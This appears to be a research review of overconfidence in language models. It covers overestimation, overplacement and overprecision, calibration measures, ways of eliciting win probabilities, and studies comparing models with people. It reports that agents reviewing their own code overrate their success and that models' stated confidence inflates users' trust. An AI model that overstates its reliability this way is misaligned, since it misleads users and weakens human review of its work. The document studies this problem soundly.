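# Overconfident self-assessment and comparative judgment in language models

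## What does it mean for a language model to be overconfident?

A person is overconfident when they expect to do better than they do, or are surer of being right than their record supports. Psychologists have measured overconfidence in people for decades. The same methods work on language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Anyone can ask a model how likely it is to answer correctly or win a game, then compare its estimate with the result. These estimates can have practical consequences. For example, a developer who lets a coding agent (a model that edits files and runs commands on its own) decide which of its changes need human review is relying on the agent's estimate of its own success.

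Developers build language models in stages. They first train a base model only to predict the next piece of text, which it does by assigning a probability to every possible continuation. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions or an agent that carries out tasks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs, a second model learns to imitate their preferences, and the language model receives a reward for outputs that the second model scores highly. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead rewards outputs that pass an automatic check, such as a comparison with the known answer to a maths problem or a set of software tests. Any of these stages could change how much confidence the finished model expresses. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues suggest in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*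 (2026) that RLHF might raise it if people prefer an assured tone.

Here, a language model's "belief" means only what its outputs and choices reveal. The evidence may be the percentage it states when asked (its verbalized confidence), the probability it assigns internally to a word such as "yes", or the bets it accepts, and these can differ. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on self-monitoring in models, reports a view that such systems have no real cognition and merely reproduce patterns from their training data. Whether or not that view is right, a model misleads users if the claims it states with 90% confidence are true only half the time.

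### Three forms of overconfidence

The standard vocabulary comes from *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008), which reviewed the research on people and found that "overconfidence" was being used for three different errors. By its count, roughly 64% of empirical studies had examined overestimation, 31% overprecision and 5% overplacement, and researchers routinely assumed that all three had the same causes.

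Overestimation means expecting a better result for oneself than one gets. Moore and Healy's example is a student who thinks she answered five quiz questions correctly but answered only three. An example from language models comes from *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), in which models attempted 100 programming tasks and a second agent, running on the same model, then inspected each finished piece of code and estimated the chance that it worked. Gemini 3 Pro solved 22% of the tasks, but its average estimate was 77%.

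Overplacement means rating oneself higher relative to others than the results justify, like a student who guesses she came top of her class when half the others beat her. A language model overplaces itself if it predicts that it will beat another model by a wide margin and the two then score the same. A model that wins by the margin it predicted has not overplaced itself, even if its forecast sounded boastful.

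Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's belief is right. The usual test is to ask for numerical ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time, then count how often they do. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 forecasting questions about quantities such as the annual shortfall in silver supply, and let the models search a news archive first. None reached 90%. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave ranges that contained the true value 79.1% of the time. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked for 95% ranges for population statistics, mostly without a search tool. Those ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. The questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but both sets of ranges were too narrow. In some older, smaller models, the confidence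 level requested hardly affected how often the ranges contained the answer. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o-mini for 90%, 95% and 99% ranges, which contained the answer 63%, 59% and 64% of the time.

A student who is certain that she failed an exam, but passed, is overprecise even though she underestimates herself. The most common experiment cannot detect such cases. When researchers ask "how sure are you that this answer is correct?", being too sure of the answer is the same as overestimating one's chance of being right. Moore and Healy criticized research on people for this, and Michael and colleagues concede that the criticism applies to their own tests of language models. To separate the two errors, researchers have to ask for more, such as a predicted score on a whole test with a range around it.

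### Measuring placement against a rival

Moore and Healy measure overplacement by taking the expected lead over a rival and subtracting the actual lead:

overplacement = (own expected score − rival's expected score) − (own actual score − rival's actual score)

Suppose a model predicts that it will score 80 on a test and that a rival will score 60. The model then scores 65 and the rival scores 70. The model predicted a lead of 20 points but finished 5 points behind, so it overplaced itself by 20 − (−5) = 25 points.

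The 25 is the sum of two errors. The model overrated itself by 15 (80 estimated, 65 actual) and underrated its rival by 10 (60 estimated, 70 actual). Another model could reach the same 25 by judging its rival accurately and overrating itself by 25, or by judging itself accurately and underrating its rival by 25. Recording only which side a model expects to win would not distinguish these cases, which presumably need different remedies.

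A model can also overestimate its own score while underplacing itself relative to a rival. If the model had expected 80 for itself and 90 for the rival, with the same results, it would still have overestimated its own score by 15. But it would have overestimated the rival's by 20, so the formula gives −5, a slight underplacement. The signs of published scores need checking because *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), which used personas such as "expert" and "layman" in place of real rivals, subtracts in the opposite order.

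### Why difficulty matters

In people, overestimation and overplacement tend not to occur together, and the difficulty of the task determines which one appears. Moore and Healy gave 82 participants 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, each of which was easy, medium or very hard. After each quiz, before seeing the answers, participants estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. They earned more money for accurate estimates.

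| Quiz | Average score | Average estimate of own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

On hard quizzes, people overestimated their own scores but thought they had done worse than others. On easy quizzes, they underestimated their scores but thought they had done better than others. Overprecision appeared at every level of difficulty. Ranges to which participants assigned 90.5% confidence contained the actual score only 73.1% of the time.

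Moore and Healy's explanation does not assume that people are vain. People have imperfect information about their own performance and worse information about everyone else's, and when information is poor, a sensible estimate stays close to the prior expectation. For example, a woman might expect a score of 5 out of 10 on a quiz, find it easy and get 9. She has a fairly good sense of how it went, so she might give her prior expectation a weight of 10% and estimate her score at 8.6. She has little to go on for other people except her own experience, so she might give the prior expectation a weight of 40% and estimate their scores at 7.4. If the others also got 9, she has underestimated herself by 0.4 and them by 1.6, so she overplaces herself by 1.2. On a hard quiz where everyone gets 1, the same weights produce estimates of 1.4 for herself and 2.6 for the others, so she overestimates her score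 and underplaces herself.

The argument holds even if people are imperfect statisticians, as long as their estimates fall between what they expected and what they experienced, and their prior expectations influence their estimates of others more than their estimates of themselves. It does not explain overprecision, as Moore and Healy acknowledge.

Language models show this pattern at least when they judge their own results. Michael and colleagues tested them on a task with adjustable difficulty and known probabilities. The model is given a person's sex and minimum age, guesses their age at death, and states its confidence that the guess is within a given number of years of the truth. The real chance is calculated from official life tables. Averaged over 11 models, stated confidence at the narrowest margin, one year, was 34.2%, while the real chance was 9.6%. At a margin of 20 years, the models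 were underconfident, stating 80.5% on average when the real chance was 92.0%. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) reports a similar result for computer tasks. All three models tested lowered their predictions on the harder of two sets of tasks, but their success fell further, so the gap between predicted and actual success widened by 2 to 3 points.

A single figure for a model's overestimation therefore depends heavily on the tasks the experimenter chose. Very hard problems will make almost any forecaster whose estimates adjust too little for difficulty look overconfident, and easy problems may make the same forecaster look underconfident. The placement half of the pattern is less certain to carry over to language models. It assumes that forecasters know themselves better than they know others, but a newly released model might have read a great deal about older rivals in its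 training data and almost nothing about itself.

### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers judge stated probabilities on two separate qualities, calibration and discrimination. Probabilities are well calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so about 70% of the claims given a probability of 70% should be true. They discriminate well when true claims get higher probabilities than false ones.

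An invented example shows how the usual measures work. A model answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence in five answers, and four are right. It states 70% confidence in the other five, and only one is right. Its average confidence is 80% and its accuracy is 50%, so it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Real evaluations need hundreds of answers, because a group of five is very little evidence of calibration.

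To compute expected calibration error (ECE), researchers group predictions into bins of similar confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. Suppose a model makes five predictions with 90% confidence and five with 70% confidence. If it gets four of the first group right, the gap is 0.10, and if it gets one of the second group right, the gap is 0.50. The ECE is then 0.30.

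Each gap counts as positive, whether confidence is above or below accuracy, because otherwise errors could cancel. If the model had stated 60% and 40% instead of 90% and 70%, its average confidence would have matched its accuracy, yet each group would still have been 20 points off. A single bin covering all ten predictions would have hidden those errors. The choice of bins therefore affects the result, and models make the problem worse because they tend to state a few round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's stated confidence on a large multiple-choice exam clustered at values such as 90, 95 and 100. It also reports relative differences in ECE of up to about 13% between 10 bins and 20.

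The Brier score, which does not use bins, is the mean squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better. The squared difference for a right answer is 0.01 at 90% and 0.09 at 70%, and for a wrong answer it is 0.81 at 90% and 0.49 at 70%. The ten squared differences add up to 2.90, so the Brier score is 0.29.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer received the higher confidence. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) gives the standard rule that a tie counts as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The five right and five wrong answers here make 25 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 16 pairs, the two answers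 tie in 8, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 1, so the AUROC is (16 + 4) / 25 = 0.80.

The model is badly overconfident but still discriminates well. Its 90% answers deserve much more trust than its 70% answers, even though neither percentage matches how often those answers are correct. Two other ways of stating confidence in the same ten answers make the distinction clearer.

| Confidence stated in the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
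|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% (the original) | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| 80% and 20% (corrected) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 50% for every answer | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Correcting the numbers to 80% and 20% removes the calibration error but does not change the AUROC, because the order of the answers stays the same. Stating 50% for every answer also brings the ECE to zero, a loophole that *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, but it doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. The Brier score distinguishes these two cases because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, it splits into a calibration part and a discrimination part. For the original predictions these are 0.13 and 0.16, and the correction removes the 0.13. But the uninformative 50% still has a better Brier score than the original predictions, so the AUROC is worth reporting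 too.

The opposite combination, good calibration with poor discrimination, is easy to produce from real data. When GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed its own finished code in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, its estimated probability of success averaged 73%, while the true success rate was 35%. Its ECE was 0.42, which a standard statistical rescaling of the estimates cut to 0.01. But this kind of rescaling keeps the estimates in the same order, and the AUROC of the original estimates was only 0.58. The corrected estimates would be right on average but would give a developer very little help in deciding which pieces of code to check.

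## How can a model's estimate of its chance of winning be measured?

Researchers need a probability before they can check calibration and discrimination. Before two models play a game, a researcher can get the first model's estimate of its chance of winning from its stated odds, its internal probabilities or its bets. These can give three different estimates for the same game.

### Stated odds

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its chance of winning as a number, which works even on commercial models whose internal probabilities aren't available. *BAS* (2026), a paper on evaluating models' confidence, uses two common versions of this method. In one, the model gives a short answer followed by a confidence between 0 and 1. In the other, it gives several possible answers with confidences that add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another. In a game, the possible answers would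 be a win, a loss and perhaps a draw.

The method assumes that the number reflects a stable assessment and not the form of the question. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested this assumption on 15 model configurations, which estimated the probability of everyday statements before and after receiving new information. Single estimates tended to cluster at the ends of the scale. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, without giving the models any more information about the statements, the share of extreme answers fell in every configuration, by between 6.5 and 39.1 percentage points.

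A model's confidence ratings sometimes carry almost no information. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked four models to rate their confidence in their answers to difficult exam questions from 0 to 100. These models answer without first reasoning in writing. Gemma 4 31B gave a rating of 100 more than 98% of the time, but all four models got fewer than half of the questions right.

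### Token probabilities

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, the pieces of text it predicts one at a time. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) describes how to turn these probabilities into a confidence score for a multiple-choice question. The method is to add up the log probabilities of each option's tokens, convert the totals back into probabilities, and rescale them so that the options sum to 1. Each extra token can only lower an option's total, which penalizes long options, so the paper also tests a version that averages over the tokens.

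For example, a model might be asked "Will you win?" with the options "yes" and "no", each a single token. If "yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "no" has 0.20, with the rest spread over other words, the rescaled probability of "yes" is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75.

That 0.75 is the probability that the model will say "yes", which may differ from the probability that it will win. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) studied models that imitate consumers choosing between brands. Sun and Zhang proved that the rescaled probability, averaged over many runs, equals the share of runs in which the model picks that option, if the software samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities. But a forecaster who thinks one side has a 60% chance will name that side as the likely winner every time, and a model that behaved this way would give "yes" a probability close to 1.

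Researchers therefore correct token probabilities against known results. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 questions to find a "temperature", a number that divides the model's raw scores before they are converted to probabilities. For GPT-4o the best value was 4.1, which turns a 99-to-1 preference between two options into about 75 to 25. The correction requires a record of similar questions with known answers, which is not available for a new game against an unfamiliar rival.

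In models that answer at once, corrected token probabilities predict correctness better than stated confidence does. In Kumaran's tests, the token probabilities had an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. This advantage disappears in reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. That reasoning largely settles the answer in advance, so the final token's probability reflects little of the earlier uncertainty. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better in four of the seven comparisons Kumaran could make on reasoning models.

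### Wagers and scores

A bet looks more revealing than a statement because a wrong answer costs something. But the size of a stake also depends on what the bettor is trying to maximize. At even odds, a bettor gains the stake by winning and forfeits it by losing. If the chance of winning is p and the bettor stakes a fraction f of its bankroll, the expected gain is

pf − (1 − p)f = (2p − 1)f

Whenever p is above 50%, each extra coin staked raises the expected gain. A bettor who maximizes expected money will therefore stake everything whether p is 51% or 99%, so the stake shows only whether p is above or below 50%.

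Someone who keeps staking everything will sooner or later lose everything. The Kelly bet, named after a 1956 paper by John Kelly, instead maximizes the long-run growth rate of the bankroll. A win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so the growth rate is

p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

At even odds, the expected logarithm of the bankroll is highest where p / (1 + f) = (1 − p) / (1 − f), which gives f = 2p − 1. A Kelly bettor with a 73% chance of winning therefore stakes 46% of its bankroll. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) gives a general formula for other odds, under which the bettor stakes nothing if its chance of winning is no better than the odds imply.

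Researchers can infer a model's estimated chance of winning from its stake only if they already know its attitude to risk. A stake of 46% implies an estimate of 73% if the model is a Kelly bettor, but 96% if it is more cautious and always stakes half the Kelly amount.

A quadratic score avoids the large swing between staking nothing and staking everything. The model reports a probability r and pays the Brier score of that single forecast as a penalty. If the model's real estimate is p, the penalty it should expect is

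p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model's report, r, affects only the first term, which is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise. The model therefore minimizes its expected penalty by reporting p. At p = 0.73, the expected penalty is 0.197 for an honest report, 0.27 for a report of 100%, and 0.25 for a report of 50%.

| Estimated chance of winning | Stake that maximizes expected money | Kelly stake | Best report under a quadratic score |
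|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| 51% | 100% | 2% | 51% |
| 73% | 100% | 46% | 73% |
| 90% | 100% | 80% | 90% |

The argument assumes that the model's output responds to the penalty. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, point out that it is hard to offer a language model a credible incentive. When they told models that their medical forecasts would be scored by squared error, the estimates of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed about as much as when the researchers repeated the original question. Llama 4 Scout's estimates changed considerably more. The small change in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 could mean that they were already reporting their best estimates, or that the announcement had no effect on them.

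### A betting experiment

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) tested wagers in a small pilot study. Six models answered 100 maths and logic questions, and three others (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking) forecast whether each answer was right. In half of the runs, the forecasting models also bet between 1 and 100,000 units of an invented currency on each prediction, at even odds, from a starting bankroll of one million. After each of the first three rounds, the forecasting models learned which predictions had been correct.

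There were 5,400 forecasts in each condition. Accuracy was 81.5% with bets and 79.1% without, a difference that could easily be chance in a study with nine runs per condition (p = .089). Larger stakes did go with better predictions:

| Stake | Number of bets | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| Over 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

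The stakes therefore helped to sort good predictions from bad ones, but they cannot be read as probabilities. The largest bet permitted at the start was 10% of the bankroll, which a Kelly bettor would stake at a probability of only 55%. The Kelly formula above also applies to one bet at a time, but the models had to divide each round's bankroll among 150 bets.

Some of the pattern may come from the design. The average bankroll grew from 1 million to 6.7 million over the four rounds, while prediction accuracy in the betting runs rose from 75% to 87%. Forecasters could therefore more easily afford large bets in the later rounds, when their predictions were better anyway. In addition, four of the six answering models got at least 90% of the questions right, while the other two got 22% and 38%. A forecaster who always bet on the four strong models and against the two weak ones would have been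 right 86% of the time without considering the questions. The large bets may mostly reflect what the forecasters had learned about which models were strong.

The forecasters also bet only on other models' answers, so the pilot cannot show whether a model would bet too much on itself. It does show that a stake can indicate how confident a model is.

### Do decisions follow the stated odds?

If a model says it has an 80% chance of winning, we would expect it to accept contests worth entering at 80% and decline the others. Kumaran tested a version of this with questions instead of contests. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence, without knowing that a decision would follow. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a fictitious user or say "I don't know".

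Stated confidence predicted this later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Across eight models and four sets of questions, its AUROC averaged 0.16 higher for the choice than for correctness. Corrected token probabilities did not have this gap.

The gap could appear even if stated confidence measured only the chance of being right. If a model withheld every answer below some level of confidence, its confidence would predict its choices very well even if it were only a rough guide to the truth. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the four models that answer at once, the remainder still predicted the choice to commit (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). This supports the view that stated confidence partly measures a readiness to stand by an answer. This interpretation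 depends on token probabilities capturing most of the model's evidence about correctness, and they capture much less of it in reasoning models.

If the same holds for contests, a model's stated 80% chance of winning may partly reflect its readiness to compete. This is a conjecture, because Kumaran's models answered questions and did not face opponents.

A model's decisions can follow its confidence in this loose sense and still ignore what is at stake. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces RiskEval, which tests whether models become more cautious as the penalty for mistakes rises. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and abstaining earns 0. The expected score from answering with confidence c is c − (1 − c)λ, so a model should answer only if c is at least λ / (1 + λ). This threshold is 50% at a penalty of 1,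 91% at a penalty of 10, and 99% at a penalty of 100.

Ten models took the test on three sets of questions. They almost never abstained, whatever the penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed with it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, GPT-5-nano's average confidence was 51% when the penalty was 10 or more, so by its own estimates it should have answered very few questions. Its decisions matched its stated confidence only 19% of the time. When Wang and colleagues replaced each model's decisions with the ones its stated confidence implied, all ten scored better. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

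Other experiments have found a much closer link. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked each model for three probability judgments and 13 decisions about the same case. The cases involved screening patients for kidney disease, forecasting social science experiments, and playing Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy among them. Smolin and Wilder then looked for a single number, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, that could account for all 16 responses.

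For the most capable models, a belief inferred from some responses predicted the others well, with scores of roughly 0.8 to 0.95 on a generalized form of AUROC. In the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of the belief inferred from all the other responses. Weaker models were less consistent, and often needed more confidence to act when the prompt described a choice as a bet than when it described the same choice in terms of a threshold or how bad errors would be. Measuring such a model's confidence with a bet would make it look less confident than it is.

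The medical experiments by Yamin and colleagues fall in between. If a model's stated probability sums up everything it has inferred about a patient, also knowing its decision should not help predict whether the patient is ill. The decision added some information in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. Including it reduced prediction error by about 5% or 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

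### Why does RiskEval give a different answer?

One explanation is that the experiments test different abilities. Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o was more likely to abstain when its confidence was low, which shows that it ranks its answers sensibly. RiskEval tests whether a model correctly adjusts the confidence threshold below which it abstains when the penalty changes. A model could abstain on its least certain answers and still set that threshold far too low.

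But Kumaran and colleagues also varied the threshold, by telling models to abstain below a stated level of confidence, and models abstained more as the level rose. Their prompt stated the threshold, while RiskEval's models had to work it out from the penalty. RiskEval's prompt also told models to provide their "best answer", which may encourage answering. Wording matters in these experiments. With the prompt that worked on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. They also left a Llama model out of the analysis because it had abstained only 4% of the time in an earlier phase. Their results show that models can follow a confidence threshold under a suitable prompt, but not that they usually do.

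Having to calculate a threshold cannot fully explain the models' errors on RiskEval, because Smolin and Wilder's strongest models came close to the right decisions when the prompt gave only costs or betting odds. But those decisions had thresholds between 5% and 33%, while RiskEval's high penalties set thresholds of at least 91%. Models that state confidence in round numbers such as 90% and 95% may not distinguish finely enough between high levels of confidence. That could explain some of the errors on RiskEval, but not those of GPT-5-nano, which kept answering even though its average confidence was near 50%.

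The most likely remaining explanation is that models have a strong habit of answering exam questions. Screening a patient and not screening one are both ordinary decisions, whereas declining to answer a test question goes against most of what a model's training rewards. The studies also tested different models, and Smolin and Wilder's included the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. To separate these explanations, researchers could give the same models RiskEval's questions with thresholds, costs and bets in turn, across the whole range from 5% to 99%.

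For now, a model's willingness to take on a challenge is weak evidence of the odds it would state. Experiments that use decisions, such as those in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), where models chose whether to accept work contracts, are more informative when they also record stated probabilities.

### Adding up both sides' odds

Contests allow a further test that doesn't require knowing who won. If two sides compete and a draw is impossible, their chances of winning must add up to 100%. If one side states a 70% chance and the other states 65%, the total is 135%, which is too high. This test is useful in debates between models, where the judge may be biased or the verdict a matter of taste.

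The idea is related to the "Dutch book", a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts them all. If each side buys a ticket that pays 1 for a win, at a price equal to its stated probability, the seller collects 0.70 + 0.65 = 1.35 and pays out 1, a profit of 0.35 whoever wins.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses guaranteed profits to measure how far a single model's forecasts contradict one another. Fifteen models were asked for the probabilities of related stock market events, such as a return falling within a certain range, with each question in a separate session. The guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, the least consistent. The two sides in the example would score 0.175 on this measure, because the profit of 0.35 comes from two tickets. Consistent forecasts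 can still be wrong, and the models' Brier scores, which measure accuracy, ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

When one model makes all the forecasts from the same information, a guaranteed profit from betting against them means that some forecast is mistaken. Two opponents usually have different information, so their estimated chances of winning can add up to more than 1 without either having made a mistake. For example, in a simple card game, each side is equally likely to receive a strong or a weak hand, independently of the other. A strong hand beats a weak one, and a coin toss decides between equal hands. A player who sees only its own strong hand should estimate a 75% chance of winning, because it has a 50% chance of facing a weak hand, which it always beats, and a 50% chance of facing another strong hand, which it beats half the time. With a weak hand, the correct estimate is 25%.

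| Hands, each pair equally likely | First side's estimate | Second side's estimate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 75% | 75% | 1.50 |
| First strong, second weak | 75% | 25% | 1.00 |
| First weak, second strong | 25% | 75% | 1.00 |
| Both weak | 25% | 25% | 0.50 |

A sum of 1.50 in one game is therefore no evidence of overconfidence. But over many games, the sums of well-calibrated estimates average 1.00, because each side's estimates must average out to its actual win rate and the two win rates add up to 1. If the average sum over a large and representative set of games is 1.35, the two sides' estimates imply 35 more wins per 100 games than are possible.

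The games must be representative because selection can produce the same result. If players entered only with strong hands, and researchers used estimates made before each player knew the opponent had also entered, every sum would be 1.50. There must also be enough games, since a short series might happen to contain many pairs of strong hands.

An average sum above 1 does not show which side is overconfident. Matches between two copies of the same model help, as long as the copies swap roles so that neither has a lasting advantage. Each copy must then win half the time on average, so an average estimate of 65% is 15 points too high. This still does not show whether the model overrates itself or underrates its opponent. An average sum of exactly 1 does not prove that the estimates are accurate, because one side's overconfidence can cancel out the other's underconfidence. For example, if evenly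 matched opponents always state 90% and 10%, their estimates sum to 1 even though each is off by 40 points.

When games can end in a draw, the two sides' estimates of winning should add up to less than 1. If 30% of games are drawn, only 70% produce a winner, so well-calibrated estimates should add up to 0.70 on average. An average sum of 0.90 would be 0.20 too high, even though it is below 1. Researchers therefore need to know how often games are drawn, but not who won the others.

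Researchers don't need to know the draw rate if they ask each side for separate probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, and count a draw as half a win. A side that gives itself a 50% chance of winning and a 30% chance of drawing has an expected score of 0.65. The two sides' expected scores should again add up to 1 on average, however many games end in a draw.

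## How far do models overrate their own answers?

The simplest test of overconfidence is to ask a model a question and then ask how likely its answer is to be right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) summarizes two early papers that used this test. Tian and colleagues (2023) reported that models trained with RLHF could state confidence that was better calibrated than their token probabilities, but were still overconfident when simply asked for a number. Xiong and colleagues (2024) tried several ways of asking, and the errors in stated confidence persisted.

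More recent models still overrate their answers on average. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on trivia, reading comprehension, logic puzzles and other tasks. The models stated 88% confidence on average and got 79% right. They were also overconfident when assessing answers supplied to them, about half of which were false. Their overconfidence isn't limited to answers they produced, although a model may trust an answer more if it is presented as its own.

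Very small models can overrate their answers much more. When Cacioli tested Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions, it got 57.2% right but gave near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers. Its confidence ratings had an AUROC of 0.55, so they barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

### People and models on the same questions

People are overconfident too. To compare them with models, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, put the same kind of question to five models and several hundred people. They wanted questions that the models were unlikely to have seen in training, so they used rules of logic to combine facts from Wikidata, a public database. For example, if a city is in a region and that region is in a country, then the city is in that country. This produced 10,000 yes-or-no questions. Each model answered, explained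 its reasoning, and then estimated the probability that its answer was correct.

Each human participant answered ten questions from a subset of 2,000 that the researchers had checked for ambiguity. The payment scheme rewarded participants for reporting their confidence honestly. A computer drew a random percentage, and if it was below the participant's stated confidence, the participant won a prize only if their answer was right. Otherwise, they won the prize with the probability drawn. Participants who overstated their confidence would therefore sometimes have the prize depend on their answer when the drawn probability gave them a better chance of winning.

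The results for the 2,000 shared questions were:

| | Correct answers | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 95% | 60 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62% | 95% | 33 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 94% | 26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 85% | 24 |
| o1 | 81% | 96% | 15 |
| People | 66% | 70% | 4 |

GPT-4o was about as accurate as the human participants but far more confident. The more advanced o1 was 15 points more accurate than the participants but still more overconfident. Stated confidence was a poor guide to which model to trust, since GPT-3.5 was about as confident as o1 but less accurate than a coin toss.

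The human figures leave out 43 people who, on at least half of the questions, gave their own answer less than a 50% chance of being right. This makes little sense with only two options, because anyone who thinks "yes" is probably wrong should answer "no". Including these people would have made the human group look even less overconfident.

Sun and colleagues then compared accuracy at different levels of confidence. When completely sure of an answer, people were right 81% of the time and GPT-4o was right 80% of the time. But for every 10-point drop in confidence, accuracy fell by about 26 points for GPT-4o and about 28 for o1, compared with only about 5 for people. On this trend, GPT-4o would be right only 54% of the time when it stated 90% confidence, overstating its accuracy by 36 points. People became less overconfident as they became less sure, and were right 54% of the time when they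 stated 50% confidence.

Sun and colleagues see this as a strong form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which those who know least overrate themselves most. They suggest that a model cannot detect what its training data left out. But the steep drop could also come from how the models use the scale. GPT-4o's confidence had a standard deviation of about 5 points, compared with 20 for people. If a model expresses all its uncertainty within the range from 85% to 100%, even a small drop in confidence will correspond to a large drop in accuracy.

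A rough calculation from the published slopes and standard deviations supports this explanation. It gives a correlation between confidence and correctness of about 0.28 for GPT-4o and 0.21 for people. GPT-4o was therefore roughly as good as people at recognizing which of its answers were doubtful, although its calibration was much worse.

Another weakness of the comparison is that only the people had a financial reason to be honest. This may account for some of the difference, although Yamin and colleagues found that telling GPT-5 that its forecasts would be scored hardly changed them.

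In a second experiment, new participants answered questions, saw a model's answers, and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, but their confidence rose by more. Overconfidence increased by 4.2 points among people who saw only the model's answer and by 7.6 points among those who also saw its stated confidence. Seeing the stated confidence made people more confident but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

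### Forecasts of real events

Forecasting questions can rule out memorized answers, because nobody knows the answers when the training data is collected. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduces KalshiBench, a set of questions from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange where people bet on future events. Five models forecast 300 yes-or-no outcomes settled after October 1, 2025, later than their training data. The prompt included an instruction to be calibrated and an explanation of what that means.

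| Model | Correct forecasts | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2, extended reasoning | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 |

All five models were overconfident, and none did much better than always answering "no", which would have been right 60% of the time. Even forecasts made with more than 90% confidence were wrong 15% (DeepSeek-V3.2) to 32% (Qwen3-235B) of the time.

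Nel also concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, because GPT-5.2 had the highest expected calibration error of the five models, at 0.395. The prompt probably caused that result. It asked for a yes-or-no answer, followed by the model's confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "yes" only 69 times, yet it gave a number above 50% for 299 of the 300 questions, so it seems to have stated its confidence in whichever answer it gave. If it answered "no" with 95% confidence, the calculation treated this as a 95% forecast of "yes" and counted a correct "no" as a large error.

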